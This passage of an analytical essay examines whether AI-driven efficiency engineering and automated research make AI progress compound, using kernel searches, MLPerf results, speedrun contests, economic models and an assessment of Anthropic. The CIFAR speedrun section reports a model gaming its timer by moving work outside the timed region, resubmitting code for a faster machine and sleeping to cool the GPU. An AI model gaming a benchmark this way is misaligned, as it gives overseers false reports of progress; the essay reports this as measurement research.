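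Cunningham and Shetty call the model simple and list its omissions. It treats agents as replacing people rather than assisting them. It also assumes that finding one improvement doesn't help anyone find the next, and that the search takes only thinking, although AI research also needs scarce compute for experiments. Their estimates of what agents could find in early 2026 are rough too, ranging from a week to a month of professional work in the same article.

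### Measurement as the limit

An agent can propose changes much faster than a GPU can test them. In CompoundingKernel's early runs, about five requests were waiting for each GPU, so more agents would only have made the queue longer. Part of the delay came from a command shell that took 12 to 15 seconds to start. After the fixes described earlier, each tested kernel occupied a GPU for 71% less time. That alone would let the same GPUs test about 3.4 times as many kernels, close to the measured increase of 3.6 times.

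Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limited their search. The evidence is good but indirect, because they changed several things at once and never varied the number of agents on its own. Their test of the controlling agent also supports this conclusion, since the agent beat the fixed formula only by making more attempts.

Agents had been running an extra test on unusual inputs for most of their kernels, which took about a quarter of the time they held GPUs. The team limited the test to each search's new best kernel and to kernels it planned to submit. The average number of these tests per kernel fell from 0.66 to 0.27, and 95% of new best kernels still got one.

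Changes to training take much more compute to measure than changes to kernels. A kernel can be timed in seconds, but a change to the learning process needs complete training runs, and small gains need many of them. Suppose the result of a run typically varies by 0.5%. A group then needs two runs of each version to distinguish a 1% gain from noise at about two standard errors, eight of each for a 0.5% gain, and 200 of each for a 0.1% gain. Those last 400 runs would take about 76 GPU-hours for the speedrun. For an ablation that takes 5 chip-days per run, they would take 2,000 chip-days, twice the monthly budget of the research group in the earlier example.

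An agent that skips these repeats will collect lucky results, as GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 did. Cheaper tokens don't reduce this part of the cost.

### Code that was not worth an expert's week

Cheap AI labour can still change which code people bother to optimize. An expert's week costs about $6,000 at $150 an hour. If that work saves 10% of a program's compute, the program has to use at least $60,000 of compute to justify it. A $200 AI search that saves the same share breaks even on a program that uses $2,000 of compute. METR made this argument in its 2025 kernel study, suggesting that AI-written kernels suit projects that use only hundreds of dollars of compute.

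Suppose a group has 200 scripts that no expert would spend time optimizing, and each will use $5,000 of compute, for a total of $1 million. If agents cut each script's compute bill by 10%, the group saves $500 per script and pays $200 for the work, a net saving of $60,000, or 6% of the total. Three quarters of the $200 pays for an hour of human review, so halving the review time would save another $15,000, while free tokens would save only $5,000.

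At the other extreme, METR guessed in 2025 that frontier laboratories spent about five engineer-years on making each new model design run efficiently. The code for these models uses enough compute to justify almost any search, even one that finds only a small gain.

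## Whether successive gains compound or run out

When engineers say their speedups compound, they may mean that the gains multiply, that new chips and models keep creating opportunities for further speedups, or that better AI finds the next gain sooner. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

### Three meanings of compounding

In the weakest sense, gains compound if they multiply. Ten successive improvements of 1% make a program 1.01¹⁰ times as fast, a gain of 10.5% rather than the 10% that adding them would give. Ten improvements of 10% give a gain of 159% rather than 100%. OpenAI uses the word in this sense in its July 2026 account of GPT-5.6, writing that single improvements may seem limited but "these wins compound". This arithmetic holds if each percentage applies to the whole job and no two improvements remove the same waste. Gains that multiply can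 still run out. If the first gain is 10% and each later one is half the size of the one before, together they make the program only about 1.21 times as fast, however many there are.

A stronger claim is that new chips and model designs keep creating room for improvement, because software written for the old ones suits them poorly. NVIDIA takes this view when it says that software optimization continues to speed up chips it has already sold.

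The strongest claim is that better AI finds the next gain sooner. OpenAI agrees and expects optimization to accelerate because GPT-5.6 produced many of the recent gains. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) go further in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, arguing that AI systems that improve their own software could compress years of progress into months, though they call the evidence preliminary.

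### The hardware ceiling

The argument that gains run out starts with utilization, the share of a chip's peak throughput that a run achieves. If utilization is 40%, better code for the same operations at the same precision can make the run at most 2.5 times as fast. That allows nine successive speedups of 10%, but a tenth would exceed the chip's peak. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this a low ceiling in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and give the example of a kernel at 50% efficiency, which can only double in speed.

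Gains usually shrink well before they reach the ceiling, because each improved kernel then takes up a smaller share of the run. In the earlier example where attention took a fifth of a run, doubling its speed made the run 1.11 times as fast. A second doubling would speed up the run by a further factor of only 1.06, and a third by 1.03, although each may be harder to achieve than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues show that the same thing can happen to AI research as a whole. Suppose a result needs two processes and AI can improve only one of them. Progress speeds up while that process uses much of the resources, then stalls once the other uses most of them. They call this a growth spurt, and someone who measured only the early part could mistake it for lasting acceleration.

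Using fewer bits per number raises a chip's maximum speed, but researchers can't keep doing this for long. Training has already moved from 16 bits to 8 and, for some models, mostly to 4. Two more halvings would leave one bit per number, and the QuEST study found the best trade-off at about 4. On a chip that does 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 16-bit, switching to 4-bit numbers and perfecting the code could make a 16-bit run at 40% utilization at most 10 times as fast.

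### Software gains on unchanged chips

MLPerf Training is an industry benchmark that measures how long a computer system takes to train a standard model to a set quality. Companies submit results about twice a year, so successive results give some idea of how much newer software speeds up existing chips.

Alongside its results for the June 2026 round, NVIDIA reported that its GB300 chip was training DeepSeek-V3 at 1,648 trillion operations per second, up from 1,298 three months earlier, a 1.27x speedup. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* puts the figure at 1,088 in November 2025, which makes the total speedup 1.51x in about seven months. Progress did not slow, since the last three months brought a larger gain than the previous four.

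NVIDIA also lists what the separate changes contributed:

- Fusing kernels and removing the ordinary processor from the training loop gained more than 8%.
- Hiding communication behind arithmetic gained 8%.
- Faster code for sending tokens to the right parts of the model gained 5%.
- Dividing the work more evenly between groups of GPUs gained 4%.

These gains multiply to 1.27, the same as the measured speedup. The match may be partly luck, because NVIDIA gives no figure for another change, which moved attention from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. But it suggests that the gains came mostly from removing different kinds of waste. The last one became more important because faster kernels had left some groups of GPUs waiting longer for others. Fixing one bottleneck can therefore make another worth fixing.

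The GB300's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic is about 5,000 trillion operations per second, so utilization rose from roughly 26% to 33%. It can rise by at most another factor of three at that precision. NVIDIA credits the work to its hardware and software engineers, not AI agents. These results therefore support the claim that new chips and models allow further gains, but not the claim that AI finds those gains sooner.

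Other MLPerf results are harder to interpret. The cloud company Lambda cut its best time for training Llama 3.1 8B from 14.25 minutes to 11.59 minutes on GB300s, but it credits both hardware and software improvements in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026). In the previous round, NVIDIA reported 42% more performance per Blackwell GPU, partly because it had switched to 4-bit training. For inference, NVIDIA reported in April 2026 that new software made the same GPUs 2.7 times as fast in the best case.

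Each new chip gives engineers new room to improve efficiency, but these software gains do not accumulate forever. Suppose every new chip starts at 20% utilization and engineers raise it to 40% before the next one arrives. They double each chip's speed, but utilization never passes 40%, so all the lasting growth comes from the chips. For a group with a fixed set of chips, only new model designs and new kinds of experiment can reopen room for software gains.

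### Changes that need less arithmetic

Gains from algorithmic changes are not capped by hardware utilization, because a better algorithm can reach the same result with less arithmetic. In the June MLPerf round, HPE trained Llama 3.1 405B on a single rack of GB300s in a division that lets companies change the training method. The first run took 475 minutes. Shortening the warm-up, the early stage when updates to the model gradually get larger, cut this to 158 minutes, and also using smaller batches cut it to 50. Faster kernels could not have produced this almost tenfold speedup unless utilization had been very low to begin with. But HPE's starting settings were poorly suited to a single rack, so a group that had already chosen good settings would gain much less.

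Over longer periods, the gains are far larger than a factor of 2.5. METR cites two estimates of how much the time or cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 has fallen since 2019. Parker Whitfill estimates that running time on the same hardware fell by a factor of 707, including gains from faster code and lower numerical precision. Hans Gundlach estimates that cost fell by a factor of about 75.

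It is less clear whether such progress can continue on fixed chips. One widely cited estimate is that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a total reduction by a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together achieved only a factor of 7.9 because their effects partly overlapped.

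The two largest improvements depended on scale. One was replacing LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, with transformers, the design behind most of today's language models. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew as the target became more demanding, and reached a factor of 29. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it to a factor of 352 at 2023 training budgets. The other was correcting how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text, which gave a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement the researchers can account for.

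The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long, and a small error in the LSTM trend would change the figure of 352 considerably. The experiments also did not test better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from data quality.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the apparent progress came from applying two ideas at ever larger scale. A group with fixed compute would get only the benefit each idea gives at that group's scale, and that benefit would not grow. The choice of baseline can hide this dependence on scale. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models becomes about 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers.

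Hardware limits don't cap the gains from algorithmic changes, and nobody knows the minimum arithmetic a given result could need. But researchers may not keep finding new ideas at a steady rate, and past algorithmic progress at a fixed scale was much slower than the best-known estimates imply.

### Seventy-seven records in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a good test of whether gains compound because the chips and the target loss stay the same, and anyone can build on the current record. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

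In April 2026, METR used Claude Code to classify every record by where its main idea came from. "Imported" ideas came directly from a paper or library, "adapted" ones needed significant changes, and "invented" ones originated in the speedrun.

| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | Using the FlashAttention 3 library | 6.7 |
| Adapted | Shortcuts between distant layers, borrowed from image models | 3.0 |
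| Invented | The Muon optimizer | 1.6 |

These three factors multiply to about 32, close to the total of 31. Contestants set the first 20 records mostly by adopting published research, and Muon was the only invention among them. A third of the later records used new inventions.

METR also rated how hard each idea was to find. Shallow changes, such as upgrading a library or adjusting a setting, and moderate ones, which took some expertise, together account for a factor of about 21. One of the best was adopting FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool, which gave a 30% speedup. Deep ideas and breakthroughs account for a factor of only about 1.5. But deep ideas kept appearing late in the contest, including a new form of attention in record 58, which suggests that the contestants had not used up the good ideas at the start.

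Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a person. All four agents were specialised research systems:

- Hiverge improved how the GPUs share work and how the model combines information from different layers.
- Locus fused the kernel that calculates the loss.
- Aster improved a kernel's use of memory.
- Station changed the schedule for the learning rate and began training on shorter texts. It also discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

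METR rated none of these changes as deep, but they closely resemble a random sample of recent human records. Four cases are too few to show that agents find shallower ideas than people do. The available information also does not show how much of the work the human partners did, how often the agents failed, or what they cost to run.

### Why the gains per record stayed steady

If the easy ideas were running out, each new record should bring a smaller gain or take more work. METR's July 2026 study, which used the speedrun to compare agents' costs with people's, found neither in the later part of the contest. From record 19 onwards, contestants cut the record time by 57% in many steps of at most 8% each, and the average step did not shrink. The work needed for each 1% reduction also did not clearly increase as the time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

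The two contestants METR interviewed said that good ideas were becoming harder to find, but that they could test ideas faster because their tools and intuition were improving. They spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One spent about 20 hours experimenting before finding the idea for a single record.

METR estimates that each 1% gain cost about $200 of work before record 19 and about $2,500 afterwards. At first, contestants copied ideas that other researchers had spent years developing. A change they invented took about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as one they copied. They eventually ran out of ideas to copy, but progress continued, and the cost of each 1% gain has so far been stable at the higher level.

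At that rate, halving the record again would take about 1,100 hours of work. METR doubts the rate will stay the same over a much wider range, and its estimates of working time are rough.

The published results also omit failures, because people submit only ideas that worked, and only if the gain is large enough to distinguish from noise. The gain per record can therefore stay steady even if nine attempts in ten used to succeed and only one in ten does now. The interviews help with this, but only for two contestants.

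Another limit is that the model started with only 124 million parameters, so some of the tricks may not carry over to large models. Contestants would also reject an idea that helps only large models, a risk described in the work on scale-dependent gains.

### Real and false gains in the CIFAR speedrun

A newer model has found a gain where earlier models found none. In the CIFAR speedrun, the image-classifier contest mentioned earlier, the target is 94% accuracy on a single A100 GPU. Evaluators gave Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five attempts each to speed up the record program, which took 1.98 seconds, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve it. Their earlier gains of about 23% were over an older, slower program. Fable cut the time by 7.6%, to 1.83 seconds, mainly by starting with smaller images. Four of its five attempts used some form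 of this idea, so it was not a single lucky find.

The automatic timer had shown a much larger improvement of 22%. Most of the difference came from specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. Fable moved data preparation outside the timed part of the program. It resubmitted identical code to get a faster machine. It also made the program sleep for 60 seconds before the timer started, so the GPU could cool down and run slightly faster.

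In several attempts, Fable turned to these tricks only after it had finished its real improvements and the test program prompted it to continue. This makes it hard to measure whether gains are running out, because an agent pressed to improve its score may find false improvements when real ones become scarce, and recorded gains can then keep rising. The evaluators had to remove the tricks and run the program 200 times to find the true gain.

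The result is some evidence that better models find gains that earlier ones miss. But Fable's main idea was already common in contests with larger images. A faster image classifier also doesn't make Fable better at research, so the speedrun contains no feedback loop.

### The returns parameter

Economists describe such a loop with a simple model, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply to software. If A is the software's efficiency and E is the research effort, then

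growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here θ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, for example because they duplicate each other's work. If β is above 0, improvements become harder to find as the software gets better. The returns parameter is r = λ/β. Over a long period of steady growth, each doubling of research effort brings r doublings of efficiency.

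Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and each improvement speeds up progress. If r is below 1, progress slows down, even though each improvement helps with the next.

The published estimates fall on both sides of 1:

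| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |

The second row comes from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), and the last two from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). By comparison, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives about 0.25 to 0.32 for the whole US economy. Software research seems to have unusually high returns, but nobody can yet tell whether they are high enough for gains to compound.

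The chess estimate has the best data because the developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, measure how much each change improves its play and record how many tests they run. For most other fields, researchers have only an average rate of progress over several years and a rough count of the people involved. They often estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Erdil and colleagues found that this shortcut probably overestimates the returns substantially for chess. Tadepalli used the same shortcut to get 1.07, dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by effort growth of 0.86, both on a logarithmic scale. Even a small overestimate would mean the true value is below 1.

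The NanoGPT speedrun seems to suggest the opposite. The cost of each 1% speedup stayed constant, which means that β is close to zero and would make r very large. But the observation covers only one doubling of speed, and METR does not expect the pattern to last.

Tadepalli also shows that efficiency gains can't sustain acceleration unless AI takes over the remaining human research tasks quickly enough. While some tasks still need people, making AI faster at the others eventually stops helping, for the same reason that a faster kernel eventually stops helping a training run. Tadepalli estimates that this second condition is probably met and that efficiency is the more likely limit. In simulations that varied all the uncertain numbers, both conditions held 49% of the time, though Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress was by far the largest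 source of uncertainty.

### How little a 1% saving feeds back

These estimates cover all software progress, and faster kernels are a small part of that. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2 and progress accelerates. A 1% gain in efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 1.01^0.1, which raises it by 0.1%. If efficiency had been doubling once a year, the next doubling would come about nine hours sooner. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.6, it would come about nine hours later, and nobody could detect either effect in a laboratory's results.

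The true effect of a gain like AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time is smaller still. The model assumes that AI does all the research and that an efficiency gain makes every part of it more productive. But AlphaEvolve's kernel sped up only the jobs that used it, and people still did much of the research. Such gains are also small compared with those from new chips, which added 1% to OpenAI's computing power about every two and a half days in 2024 and 2025.

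A loop this weak can still matter if many gains follow one another and AI takes over most of the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else held research back. Their calculation also relies on estimates made while laboratories were rapidly adding compute.

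Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is now. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Judging by past models, making training about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to the index. They assume that r is 1, meaning that efficiency grows in proportion to research effort. Progress would then sustain its own acceleration only if those 6.5 points made research more than 2.7 times as productive, which is a gain of more than about 15% per point.

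The best available estimate is that each point of model improvement raises productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that AI made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when AI had little clear effect on productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, and a lower one would put the loop further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect the gain per point to be rising.

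## From more experiments to faster research

A group that can run 25% more experiments will make less than 25% more progress, because someone still has to think of the extra experiments and interpret the results. The benefit depends on how far extra compute can make up for a shortage of people and ideas.

### A weight for compute

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A simple one for AI research is

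rate of progress = θ × K^w × L^(1−w)

Here K is the compute available for experiments, measured by how much work it can do, and L is research labour by people or AI agents. θ is a constant, and w is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. Doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, while doubling only K multiplies it by 2^w. If w is one half, raising K by 25% makes progress 1.25^0.5, or about 1.12, times as fast.

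The gain is smaller than 25% because each input needs the other. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and that extra compute is useless without ideas worth testing.

Nobody knows w precisely. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, uses 0.45 but describes 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible. The table shows how much faster research would go with each weight.

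| Extra capacity | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 12% | 3.5% | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| 25% | 6.9% | 11.8% | 16.9% |
| 100% | 23% | 41% | 62% |

A laboratory's spending provides another estimate of w. If the laboratory divides its budget well, an extra dollar buys as much progress whether it goes to chips or to staff. Cunningham and colleagues show that the weight of each input then equals its share of research spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the rest, w would be about two thirds, and 25% more capacity would speed up research by 16%. This method measures what the laboratory believes chips are worth, because a laboratory that misjudges their value will spend the wrong share on them.

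The effect on overall AI progress is smaller, because part of that progress comes from larger training runs. Redwood Research guesses that algorithms account for two thirds of progress and larger runs for one third. With that split and w at 0.45, 25% more experiments would speed up overall progress by about 7%.

### When labour cannot replace experiments

In this formula, enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of compute. That may be wrong. If an idea has to be tested in a large run, ten times as many researchers can't test it any sooner on the same chips.

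The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and if it is below 1, they are complements. The more general formula is

rate of progress = θ × (wK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

As σ approaches 1, this becomes the earlier formula. The table assumes that w is one half and that K and L both start at 1. The last column shows the effect of 25% more compute once AI has multiplied research labour by ten.

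| σ | Gain from 25% more compute now | Rate of progress with ten times the labour | Gain from 25% more compute after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 12% | 4.6 times | 5% |
| 1 | 12% | 3.2 times | 12% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 1.8 times | 22% |
| 0 | 0% | No change | 25% |

The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ, hardly affects the value of a 25% gain today unless it is close to zero. It matters much more if AI labour becomes abundant. In that case, if compute and labour are complements, chips become the bottleneck and research speeds up almost as much as the code does.

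Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When pay rises relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use more compute per employee, and σ can be inferred from the size of that increase. Their estimate of 2.58 implies that if pay doubled relative to the price of compute, a laboratory would use about six times as much compute per employee.

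But frontier models have grown, and so have the experiments needed to improve them. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, replacing compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, measured as research compute divided by the compute used for training models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The two results differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

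The data are too weak to settle the question. They include only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The second estimate depends on this ratio, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. Using a broader definition of research, Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost about nine times as much as final training.

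Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and compute, then compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In a note about this work, METR (2026) lists experiments and compute among the possible bottlenecks to faster AI progress, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

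Whitfill and Wu point out that, in their second model, better algorithms do not increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because they help training runs and experiments equally. The same can be true of faster code. Suppose a laboratory has enough research compute for ten experiments the size of its final training run, and all its code becomes 1.25 times as fast. If the final run stays the same size, the laboratory can run 12.5 experiments of that size. If it uses the speedup to make the final run 1.25 times as large, a full-size experiment grows by the same factor, and the laboratory can still run only ten.

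### Efficiency gains and new chips

A laboratory can also get more capacity by buying or renting chips. If its compute grows by a factor of G each year, a 25% gain in efficiency is equivalent to ln 1.25 / ln G years of growth. At OpenAI's fourfold annual growth in 2024 and 2025, this is the roughly two months mentioned earlier. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the gain is equivalent to 2.2 months of growth.

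The same gain will be worth more if chip growth slows. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, which will be harder to sustain once they use a much larger share of the world's compute. If a laboratory's compute only doubled each year, a 25% gain would be worth almost four months of growth.

The gain puts a laboratory two months ahead and keeps it there if the faster code also suits the next chips. It does not make capacity grow faster afterwards. To match fourfold yearly growth through software alone, engineers would need another 25% speedup every two months. NVIDIA achieved a 1.51-fold speedup on its GB300 in about seven months, when the chip was still new, a rate of roughly a doubling each year.

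Two months of growth is still worth a lot of money. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research and development compute in 2025, so 25% more compute would have cost about $2 billion.

### More experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI began tracking the number of experiments per active experimenter in January 2025, and the number was highest in August 2026. It rose along with Codex use, but OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly.

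Researchers can run more experiments because they have more chips, the experiments are smaller, agents write and launch them faster, or the code runs faster. Only making the code faster is efficiency engineering. If a researcher goes from 10 experiments a week to 20 of the same size while chip time per researcher grows 1.6-fold, better use of each chip accounts for the remaining factor of 1.25. OpenAI's account doesn't include chip time per researcher or the size of the experiments, so outsiders can't separate the causes.

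Agents can also save chip time without speeding up any code. OpenAI staff say coding agents are very good at troubleshooting research infrastructure, and one team has stopped holding help sessions for researchers. If fewer runs crash or start with the wrong settings, the same chips complete more useful experiments.

### A steady trend at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company credited this to more compute and organizational investment.

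In a late November interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, nevertheless said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, since a company can release models more often without its index rising faster. AI may also have helped keep progress from slowing.

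Neither statement measures efficiency engineering. If w is one half, a saving like AlphaEvolve's 1% would speed up research by about 0.5%, too little to show up in a capability index.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence of faster progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

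Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

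METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Readers can't fully check this judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The doubling must plausibly be due to AI automating research, not to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

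Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli objects that the compute used for research matters too. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more chips, and Tadepalli calculates that counting the growth in research compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

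Under Redwood Research's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, doubling the pace of research would require labour to become 3.5 times as productive if research compute stayed the same, but only twice as productive if compute also doubled.

Efficiency engineering complicates the argument because it increases effective compute without adding chips. If AI writes a faster kernel, the gain does not appear in a count of chips and may not appear in a survey of researchers' productivity. METR's 80% does not separate faster kernels from faster coding, better ideas or any other help from AI. In the production function with w at 0.45, making every experiment 1.25 times as fast would speed up research by 11%, about a seventh of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Efficiency engineering alone would have to make every experiment 4.7 times as fast to double the pace of research.

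### Where freed chips go

Chips freed from one project rarely stay idle for long. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

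These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the GPUs. For every 1,000 GPUs originally in use, Astra's allocation fell from about 255 to 104, while the allocation for other models rose from 745 to 873. The combined allocation therefore fell by only about 23. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers moving some of their training and experiments to other models.

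These chips were freed by a restriction rather than a speedup, and the figures cover only one week of one kind of work. Still, they suggest that OpenAI's researchers had other experiments ready to run. Teams do not always switch to other work so quickly. When OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system on July 20, reinforcement learning compute fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions.

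Laboratories may also use freed chips to run AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July statement that the share of research compute used by its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the starting share, which must have been 1% or less. If the share had grown from 0.2% to 20%, the agents would have used about as much compute as a 1.25-fold speedup frees. The laboratory would then have more research labour but would run no more experiments than before.

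Researchers can also use the savings to run larger experiments, which may be more informative but leave the number of experiments unchanged. If a company or government limited the number of chips available for research, faster code would reduce the limit's effect. A group that lost a fifth of its chips could still run all the same experiments if its code became 1.25 times as fast.
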